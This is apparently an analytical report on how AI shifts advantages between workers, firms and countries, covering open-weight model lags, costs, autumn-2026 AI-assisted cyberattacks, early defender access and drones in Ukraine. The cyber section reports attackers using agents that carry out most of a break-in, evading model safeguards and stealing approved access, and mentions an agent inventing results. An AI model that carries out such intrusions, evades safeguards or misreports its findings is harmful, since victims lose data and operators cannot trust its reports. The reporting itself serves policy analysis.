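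In the mathematical model in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks, while productivity depends on the thinly staffed tasks that slow everything else down. Better AI can therefore raise productivity while inequality rises or falls. Demirer and colleagues found such a bottleneck in software. The latest tools together raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of finished releases by only 30%, which they attribute to people still having to review and ship the code. Workers who can do the scarce remaining step are well placed to ask for higher pay.

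The trials also gave every participant in the AI group the same tool. Outside the trials, a wealthy person or company can run better models, and many more agents at once, than a novice with a free account. This matters most in contests that one side has to lose, such as lawsuits.

Workers can become more equal without gaining power as a group. The assistant learned how to handle customers from the best support agents' conversations, and the company keeps it if those agents leave. Before the assistant, those agents could ask for a raise because their skill was hard to replace. Novices gained some of that skill, but they can't bargain with it either, since the company can give the same assistant to anyone it hires.

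## Measured gaps between AI developers, firms and countries

People, companies and governments outside the trials on individuals choose from many models, and the best ones come from a few developers in two countries. How much AI helps a challenger depends on the quality and price of the models available to it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Testers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as an open-weight model and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337,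 a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. Lags measured at each model's release show no clear trend over more than two years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

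Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, slightly more than the three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025. Its rule is lenient, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The best closed models were also 8 points ahead on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

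The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag in April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones (CAISI, 2026). The centre used a method from exam scoring, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task rises with the model's ability and falls with the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from all the results. On the centre's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

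In DeepSeek's own results, the same model matched American models that were only two months old. The two sets of results differ mainly in the choice of tests. On maths competition problems from 2024, GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored 95% or 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 78%, 60% and 44% respectively. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 tests, similarly found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones.

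Epoch AI thinks it plausible that developers of open models train harder towards public tests. Another reason may be that many public tests have become too easy, so good and very good models score nearly the same. Either way, the private tests are probably the better guide to how well a model does work it has not seen before.

CAISI, since renamed, has a stake in the comparison. Its tasks include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. In its next result, which was more favourable to a Chinese developer, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) about level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025), a lag of six months.

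In hacking skills, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AISI. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. It warned that these measurements could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

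Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest closed models in July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. In August, Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity test, as Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broader set of cyber tests.

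Each lag in this table is the time open models take to reach a fixed level of capability that closed models have already reached.

| Tester | Open model | Subject | Lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best on each day, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months | Slightly wider than in 2023–25 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months | – |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months | Narrower than in April |
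| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months | Narrower than in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | – |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 2 months at release | Narrower than Kimi K3 in July |

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, it was 175 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The scores in Amazon (2026) show how much such comparisons depend on the test.

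| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's own software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

Open models lead closed ones in the first two rows. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that Kimi had also passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. Closed models are far ahead in the last row, which uses real tasks from Amazon's businesses, from retail to chip design. Amazon kept these tasks out of Ergo's training, but it built both the test and the model, and its engineers know what such tasks look like. That may be why Ergo beats Kimi on Amazon's tasks and loses to it on the other three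 tests.

Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's strongest model. Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison, so the gap between Ergo and the frontier is probably larger than 20 points. But Ergo beat GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Opus 4.8 (40.8), the previous generation of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Amazon markets Ergo as one of the fastest and cheapest models available, while The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes that buyers accept tradeoffs in performance and licence terms. Whether a cheaper model saves money depends on what its failures cost. Suppose, with invented prices, that Opus costs $10 a task and Ergo $1. On 100 tasks, Opus costs $1,000 and leaves 15 unsolved, while Ergo costs $100 and leaves 35. Ergo saves $900 but leaves a person 20 more failures to deal with, so it is cheaper only if each one costs less than $45 to fix, which is 27 minutes for a programmer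 paid $100 an hour. A firm could also try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus, if its staff can tell which tasks failed.

### A short lag can hide a growing lead

A follower's lag depends on when the leader passed the follower's present level, so the leader's later releases don't change it. By 3 December Fable 5.2 had raised the frontier to 368 points, 31 above Kimi, without increasing Kimi's lag. An earlier comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), also separates the lag in time from the gap in points. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

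If the leader improves at a steady speed, its lead is roughly that speed multiplied by the follower's lag. But the speed seems to have changed. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

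In a toy example, two developers each improve by one unit a month, and the follower is four months behind. The leader then doubles its pace to two units a month.

| What the follower does | Lag and lead after 4 months | Lag and lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old speed | 4 months, 8 units | 8 months, 16 units |
| Copies the leader, always 4 months later | 4 months, 8 units | 4 months, 8 units |
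| Doubles its speed as well | 2 months, 4 units | 2 months, 4 units |

For the first four months, a follower that keeps its old speed has the same lag as one that copies the leader, because it is still passing levels that the leader reached at the old pace. Lags are therefore slow to show that a leader is pulling away. They can also shrink misleadingly, as in the last row, where the lag halves although the leader is as far ahead as before. So AISI's shorter lag for hacking skills doesn't prove that the closed models' lead in those skills had shrunk.

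Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November suggests that Moonshot, at least, has become faster. Followers can also use AI for research. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. But followers will benefit less if the research speed-up comes from models that only Anthropic can use, or from having more chips to run them on.

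#### Models that nobody outside can use

Epoch AI and Raschka compare public models, and both note that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a follower two months behind the public frontier is five months behind the company's own researchers.

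The public lag is the right measure for customers, who can't buy unreleased models, but the private lag matters more in a race to improve AI. The gap between private and public models may be growing, since safety concerns are now a reason to hold models back, but outsiders have no regular measurements of it.

### The price of leading and the price of following

The leaders' spending advantage is widening quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced systems is growing two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

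Followers have needed far less compute to match the leaders' earlier results. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 trillion trillion computing operations and that OpenAI used about 66 trillion trillion for GPT-5, though it calls the second figure speculative. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150, a difference within the margin of error. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year and nothing else helped, a developer with an eleventh of the compute would have taken about 2.2 years to catch up (ln 11.4 ÷ ln 3). Some mixture of distillation, faster progress in algorithms and knowing which ideas had already worked must explain why Moonshot took less time.

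Chips still limit what a follower can do with a good model. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights helps, because other companies can then run the model on their own machines. Moonshot gives up some income but reaches users it could not have paid to serve itself.

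Open models are often much cheaper to use, but the gap depends on the comparison. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. CAISI compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar overall ability, and found that DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across seven tests. Much of the open models' price advantage is therefore over older flagship models that a careful buyer would already have stopped using.

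Economists disagree about whether these costs must end in an industry of a few giants. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that concentration comes from the technology itself. Progress depends on larger models, larger models need chips and data, and companies that invested early learn more and earn more to reinvest. This argument fits the spending figures better than it fits the number of capable developers. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable open-weight systems. Anthropic was a start-up in 2021, and by August 2026 its annualised revenue exceeded $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Newcomers have so far been able to enter both at the frontier and a few months behind it, but entering at the frontier costs more every year.

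### Firms that buy AI

Larger firms were the first to adopt AI. Firooz and colleagues, who used job adverts as a sign of adoption, found that the listed American companies that went on to ask for AI skills already had larger sales in 2010 than those that didn't. Companies whose adverts shifted most towards AI also grew faster between 2010 and 2025, though a growing company may simply be hiring more workers of every kind. The share of all American job adverts asking for AI skills rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to over 2.5% in 2025, rising faster after ChatGPT's release.

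Measuring AI adoption by job adverts probably exaggerates the lead of large firms. A two-person law firm can adopt AI by subscribing to a service, without advertising for a machine-learning engineer. The Census Bureau, which surveys firms directly, also finds that large firms use AI more. Small businesses nevertheless expect AI to help them compete with larger rivals, according to a survey by Salesforce, which sells AI to them.

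The link between AI and concentration has faded, both for the top firm's share of sales and for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. This index adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so it is high when a few firms dominate. Between 2010 and 2018, an industry with one standard deviation more growth in AI adverts had a rise in the index about 30% larger. Between 2019 and 2025 the difference was under 1%. The link between AI and markups has weakened much less. The same difference in AI adverts was associated with markups about 5% higher in the first period and 4% higher in the second. This suggests that firms in industries that use more AI have kept gaining power over prices, even though those industries no longer concentrate faster than others.

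Firooz and colleagues' model predicts roughly this sequence, with large firms gaining first and smaller ones later winning sales back. But the data so far show only that the first stage has ended. The relationship after 2019 is about zero, and it would be negative if smaller adopters were now eroding the leaders' position. The timing also fits the model poorly, because concentration should rise until about 15% of firms use AI, and adoption was probably below that for most of 2019–25.

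The kind of AI may explain the change better than the number of adopters. Firooz and colleagues describe a study by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheaper computing, such as Amazon's cloud service, mainly helped companies with a lot of data and raised concentration. Better ways to process raw text, which led to today's language models, helped smaller companies that had used little AI. Before language models, a firm needed its own data to get much out of AI, but now it can rent a model that somebody else has already trained.

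Other evidence suggests that AI favours large firms. Firooz and colleagues also cite research linking AI adoption in China to more concentrated industries. In American research they cite, large firms were more likely to let AI set their prices, and then grew faster and charged higher markups.

None of these figures can show whether AI helps new companies enter a market. The American concentration figures cover only listed companies, so they exclude a start-up until it goes public, even if it takes customers from all of them. The Kenyan trial is a rare direct test on small businesses, and it found that AI advice widened the gap between strong and weak ones. But it tested only existing businesses, and a person without one might gain more from cheap legal, accounting and programming help.

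### Countries

The gap between countries is widest in compute. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. The American lead over everyone else grew between early 2024 and the end of 2025, as five American companies raised their share of the world's AI computing capacity to 71%. Rising costs widen the gap for countries outside the top two. A government that can pay for a tenth of a frontier system today will be able to pay for between a twentieth and a thirty-fifth of one next year on the same budget.

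China's position looks much stronger when measured by models. On CAISI's tests, its best public model was eight months behind the American frontier in the spring of 2026 and about six months behind in the summer. China leads in open-weight models, where Amazon is behind. These lags again measure how much later one side reaches the same capability as the other. The American lead in test scores may have grown over the same months, as may any lead from models that American companies keep in-house.

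Countries other than the United States and China are further behind. The French company Mistral publishes one of the few large models from these countries. Its Large 4 scored 39.4 on Amazon's software tasks, close to Anthropic's previous generation and well behind both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5. One company's result on one test is weak evidence, but Mistral is among the best-placed developers outside the two leading countries, so most other countries would probably do worse.

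For most countries, the practical question is whose models they use and on what terms. Events in June 2026 showed the risk of depending on another country's models. The American government required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

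Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can switch off its copy. Chinese developers supply most of the best open-weight models. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes a study by Mozilla, which has long promoted open software, that found a similar lag and much lower prices. Countries unable to train a frontier model can therefore run models that are only a few months behind the leading ones.

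Running Kimi K3.1 Pro takes a lot of hardware. It has about three trillion parameters, and at one byte each, the weights alone take up three terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than twenty Nvidia H200 chips. A ministry or a bank can afford that, but a small clinic would have to rent the model. Smaller models that need less hardware catch up after a delay. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

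A downloaded model also becomes outdated, so a country that builds its services on Kimi depends on Moonshot to keep publishing better versions. Moonshot may stop if selling access becomes profitable enough, or if Beijing tells it to. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries spread their risk by negotiating guaranteed access to American models, running models on their own hardware where they can, keeping open-weight models as a fallback, sharing computing with neighbours and training their own specialists. They don't think most countries can keep up with the leaders by training their own frontier models.

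They also find that open weights are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. In August, Semafor cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese sides in AI. Under such a rule, a country that adopted Chinese models in case it lost access to American ones could lose that access as a result.

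## Records from cyberattacks and the battlefield

Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones at hacking, but an attacker doesn't need the best model to break into a system that its owner has neglected for years. When AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, British officials found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using programs, written by security professionals to test defences, in which an AI agent carries out most of a break-in by itself. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found these programs faster and more thorough than human attackers, and cheap to run on a large scale. Attackers combined them with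 open-weight models, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The programs are easy to detect, at least for now, and the NCSC thought that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The most prominent of these programs, Artex, came out in July as free software, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but taking down the original did little to stop the copies, as with PGP in the 1990s.

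The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been using AI since at least October against governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but have a person approve payments. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The FBI did not name victims or culprits or say how many incidents there were. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

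Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data within days of discovering them. In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, the Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) counted the reports that involved unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
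| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate of reports was five times higher in October than in September, but the number of attacks may have grown much less. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same break-in. If an attacker got into one cloud provider with 200 corporate clients, the commission could receive 201 reports. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind are becoming more common. Reports are also counted by the date they were made, so an October report might describe an August break-in that a company found only when it checked its systems after reading about a rival's breach.

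The figures are also too low because they leave out banks, telecoms companies and government bodies, which report elsewhere, and every break-in that nobody noticed. They therefore cover attackers who draw attention to themselves, such as criminals who publish stolen data, better than skilled attackers such as careful spies, who may go unnoticed.

They also don't show how many attacks AI caused. Nippon.com's staff write that people think AI helped with many of the breaches, but the commission's table doesn't separate those cases, and there is no similar country without AI for comparison. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office suspected AI too, but it also found several leaks that seemed to result from missing basic protections (梅林, 2026, *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起*). Such companies might have lost their data to an ordinary criminal a year later, even without AI.

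Even the British account changed within a month. On 3 November, NCSC officials said that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit flaws (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said attacks had risen markedly in September. Perhaps reports of the September attacks reached it late. Or both statements may be right, if attackers were mainly using weaknesses that defenders had known about for years rather than newly found ones.

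### Who gained

Less skilled criminals benefit most clearly. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the victim and asked the agent to find a way in, which it did within 90 minutes. Loui also said that many groups use older open models such as DeepSeek's because their safeguards are easy to get around (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The trial of 157 people described earlier found little benefit to novices, but an agent like this one leaves the attacker far less to do.

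Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how well users organised the AI's work, rather than their technical skill, now separated the dangerous ones from the rest. This resembles the finding from office work that directing agents has become a skill in itself. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught, so it misses those who evaded detection or ran open models on their own machines.

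States have gained too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a September 2025 campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and the agent sometimes invented results, so people had to check its claims. China already had plenty of skilled hackers, and the agent let them attack more targets at once.

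Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, expect AI agents to help smaller states disrupt larger ones, and the leading powers to keep the best systems for themselves. The autumn warnings don't show whether this is happening, because the agencies didn't name the attackers.

Defenders gained less in the short run. The NCSC's David Chismon has explained that an attacker's agent can tell immediately whether it has got in, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. A defender's agent works on systems that people are using, has no clear sign of success, and can shut down the business by mistake, so a person has to approve its actions, which slows it down. In September Chismon called it "an inconvenient truth" that defenders can't use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

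Money gave defenders only limited protection. Sony Life Insurance, All Nippon Airways and the owner of Muji were among the companies that reported possible leaks in late October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Large companies have more systems to protect and more data worth stealing, but they can also afford to improve their security. Small organisations can't hire large security teams or the best specialists, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. AI therefore probably narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers while widening the gap between well-run and badly run defenders.

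### The race over PHP

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Attackers could have used the flaws to break into a huge number of sites, so the sites' safety depended on whether their owners installed the fixes first.

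Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out the details before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, SC Media UK wrote in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

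Defenders seem to have had the advantage for at least the first five days. They had found the flaws before any known attacker, and large organisations had staff who could react within hours. Small site owners mostly depend on their hosting company. If it updates PHP for everyone, a village shop gets the fix as quickly as a bank does, but an owner who runs an old server alone may never install it. Five days is too short to rule out break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed. The flaws probably didn't cause Japan's surge, which came before the fixes, unless attackers had found them independently.

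Rushing to install fixes can also cause problems. Johnson reports that American policymakers were dealing with outages that year, which seemed to come partly from the mass installation of fixes for flaws AI had found. Chismon's point about defenders breaking their own systems also applies to updates.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

PHP's defenders had a short head start because friendly researchers happened to look first. An AI developer can create a longer one by letting approved defenders use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to roughly forty others that maintain important software. New Zealand's NCSC reports in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that the model found thousands of serious flaws,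 some of them in major operating systems. The model was also the first to complete both simulated attacks that AISI was then using as tests.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Suppose attackers get an equally good model after five months, which is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for open models. A phone maker finds and fixes its flaws in a month, and its phones update themselves within two weeks, so its customers are protected three and a half months before attackers get the model. A factory uses the same software supplier but can't install the fixes until its next shutdown, eight months after their release, so it is exposed for four months. The exposure could begin sooner, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

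First access therefore favours the companies that make widely used software, and everyone whose devices update automatically. A poor household with a recent phone may gain as much as a rich one. First access does much less for hospitals with old equipment that manufacturers no longer support, or for small companies with custom software that nobody on the approved list will examine. Approval also gives large companies a tool for checking their own products early, which their smaller competitors lack.

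Foreign defenders also risk being cut off by Washington, which showed in June that it could do so. Britain is better placed than most. By June its government was using frontier models to find flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover (Witts 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*).

Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement. In November it released Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. Attackers can still get round this scheme by stealing an approved customer's access, and each new generation of models restarts the race. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw, according to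 KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Nobody knows how many attacks early access has prevented. There had been no wave of attacks on newly found flaws by early November, which could mean that early access worked or that attackers had enough old flaws to exploit.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine

In war, the nearest equivalent to a free hacking agent is a small drone built from hobby parts. Before 2023 many scholars doubted that drones would help weaker armies much. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argued this in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), which found that drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and needed support from other forces that weak armies often lack. The study mostly covered larger drones that fired missiles and cost far more than those later used in large numbers at the front in Ukraine.

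From 2023 both sides in Ukraine used huge numbers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from the drone's camera. One costs around $500. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated that small drones caused 60% to 70% of the damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets, and that most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them. The low price makes up for these failures. If 30% arrive and a fifth of those destroy a tank, Ukraine spends about $8,300 on 17 drones to destroy a tank worth several million dollars.

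The share of losses attributed to drones may be somewhat too high, because drones film their own hits while mines and shells don't. More importantly, we can't tell from it which side gained. Roman Kostenko, who led the defence committee in Ukraine's parliament, told the New York Times in 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. A weapon that kills both armies at the same rate may leave the balance unchanged. Measuring the effect of drones on that balance would require knowing how the war would have gone without them, given that Ukraine was short of artillery shells and Russia had many more.

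The clearest evidence that drones narrow the gap between weaker and stronger militaries comes from attacks at sea and behind the front. Ukraine had almost no warships, but in early 2024 its explosive drone boats sank several ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Together with missiles, they drove the fleet away from the western Black Sea. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia by lorry and attacked bombers at their bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated about 20.

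#### Russia's answer

Orwell argued that a weapon helps the weak only if the strong have no answer to it. Russia has found several answers to Ukraine's drones. The first was jamming the radio link between drone and pilot. Watling and Reynolds estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Both sides then developed drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and Russia was the first to use them on a large scale.

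Russia also matched Ukraine's drone production. President Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and Ukraine's defence ministry bought about as many that year. Cheap drones then helped Russia, the larger country. Its long-range attack drones cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each, while an interceptor missile for an American Patriot system costs about $4 million. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 attack drones and decoys. Ukraine reported stopping over nine in ten, but it could not have afforded to do so with Patriots, and it has developed interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars.

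Organisation also mattered. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, while Russia built specialist drone units and later a similar branch. Ukraine reorganised faster at first, which fits Horowitz's view that even a cheap weapon favours whoever reorganises faster. Both armies depend on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, which gives China, the largest maker of small drones, some power over both.

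The 2022 study underestimated how much damage cheap drones would do, but its argument that drones don't remove a larger army's advantages has held up better. Russia kept taking territory slowly in 2024 and 2025. Drones probably helped Ukraine prevent a faster defeat, but they did not make the two countries equally strong.

#### What AI adds

Most of this came from cheap hardware, and human pilots steered nearly every drone. AI has mainly helped by guiding drones over the last stretch, after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Bondar (2025) estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that this guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

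With a $500 drone and a 15% success rate, a hit costs about $3,300. If an AI module adds $100 and raises the rate to 75%, a hit costs $800. Both figures are tiny compared with the price of a tank, so the cheap drone does more than the AI to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger armies. AI matters more where pilots are scarce or jamming is heavy. Small and large armies can both copy the software, so the advantage could shift between them from one battle to the next.

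Great powers have started to buy cheap drones too, though sometimes at higher prices. In December 2025 the Pentagon asked companies for 30,000 small attack drones at about $5,000 each, roughly ten times the Ukrainian price. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts and aims for it to begin operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 that DefenseScoop reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The United States can easily afford the drones, but it is less certain that it can change how its forces train and fight as quickly as Ukraine did.

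## Which companies want AI restricted, and whether their positions follow their interests

Unlike most drone makers, several AI developers have asked governments to restrict the technology they sell. Critics call this regulatory capture, a way of burdening rivals. The developers say they are worried about what their own products could do. One way to weigh the two explanations is to compare what each company has supported with what it would want if it cared only about profit.

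### What profit alone would predict

A company that sells access to closed models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, loses customers when someone publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good. Nvidia sells chips, and every new model gives someone a reason to buy more chips. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) concludes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. The table extends the idea to two other disputes.

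| What the company sells | Examples | Limits on open weights | Chip export controls | Testing or licensing of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI | For | For | For, if rivals pay more or wait longer |
| Open-weight models | Moonshot, Mistral | Against | Against, if Chinese | Against, if published weights would struggle to pass |
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD | Against | Against | Against, if fewer models come out |
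| Cloud services | Microsoft, Amazon | Against | Mixed | Little at stake |
| Applications | Replit, Perplexity | Against | Little at stake | Against, if prices rise |

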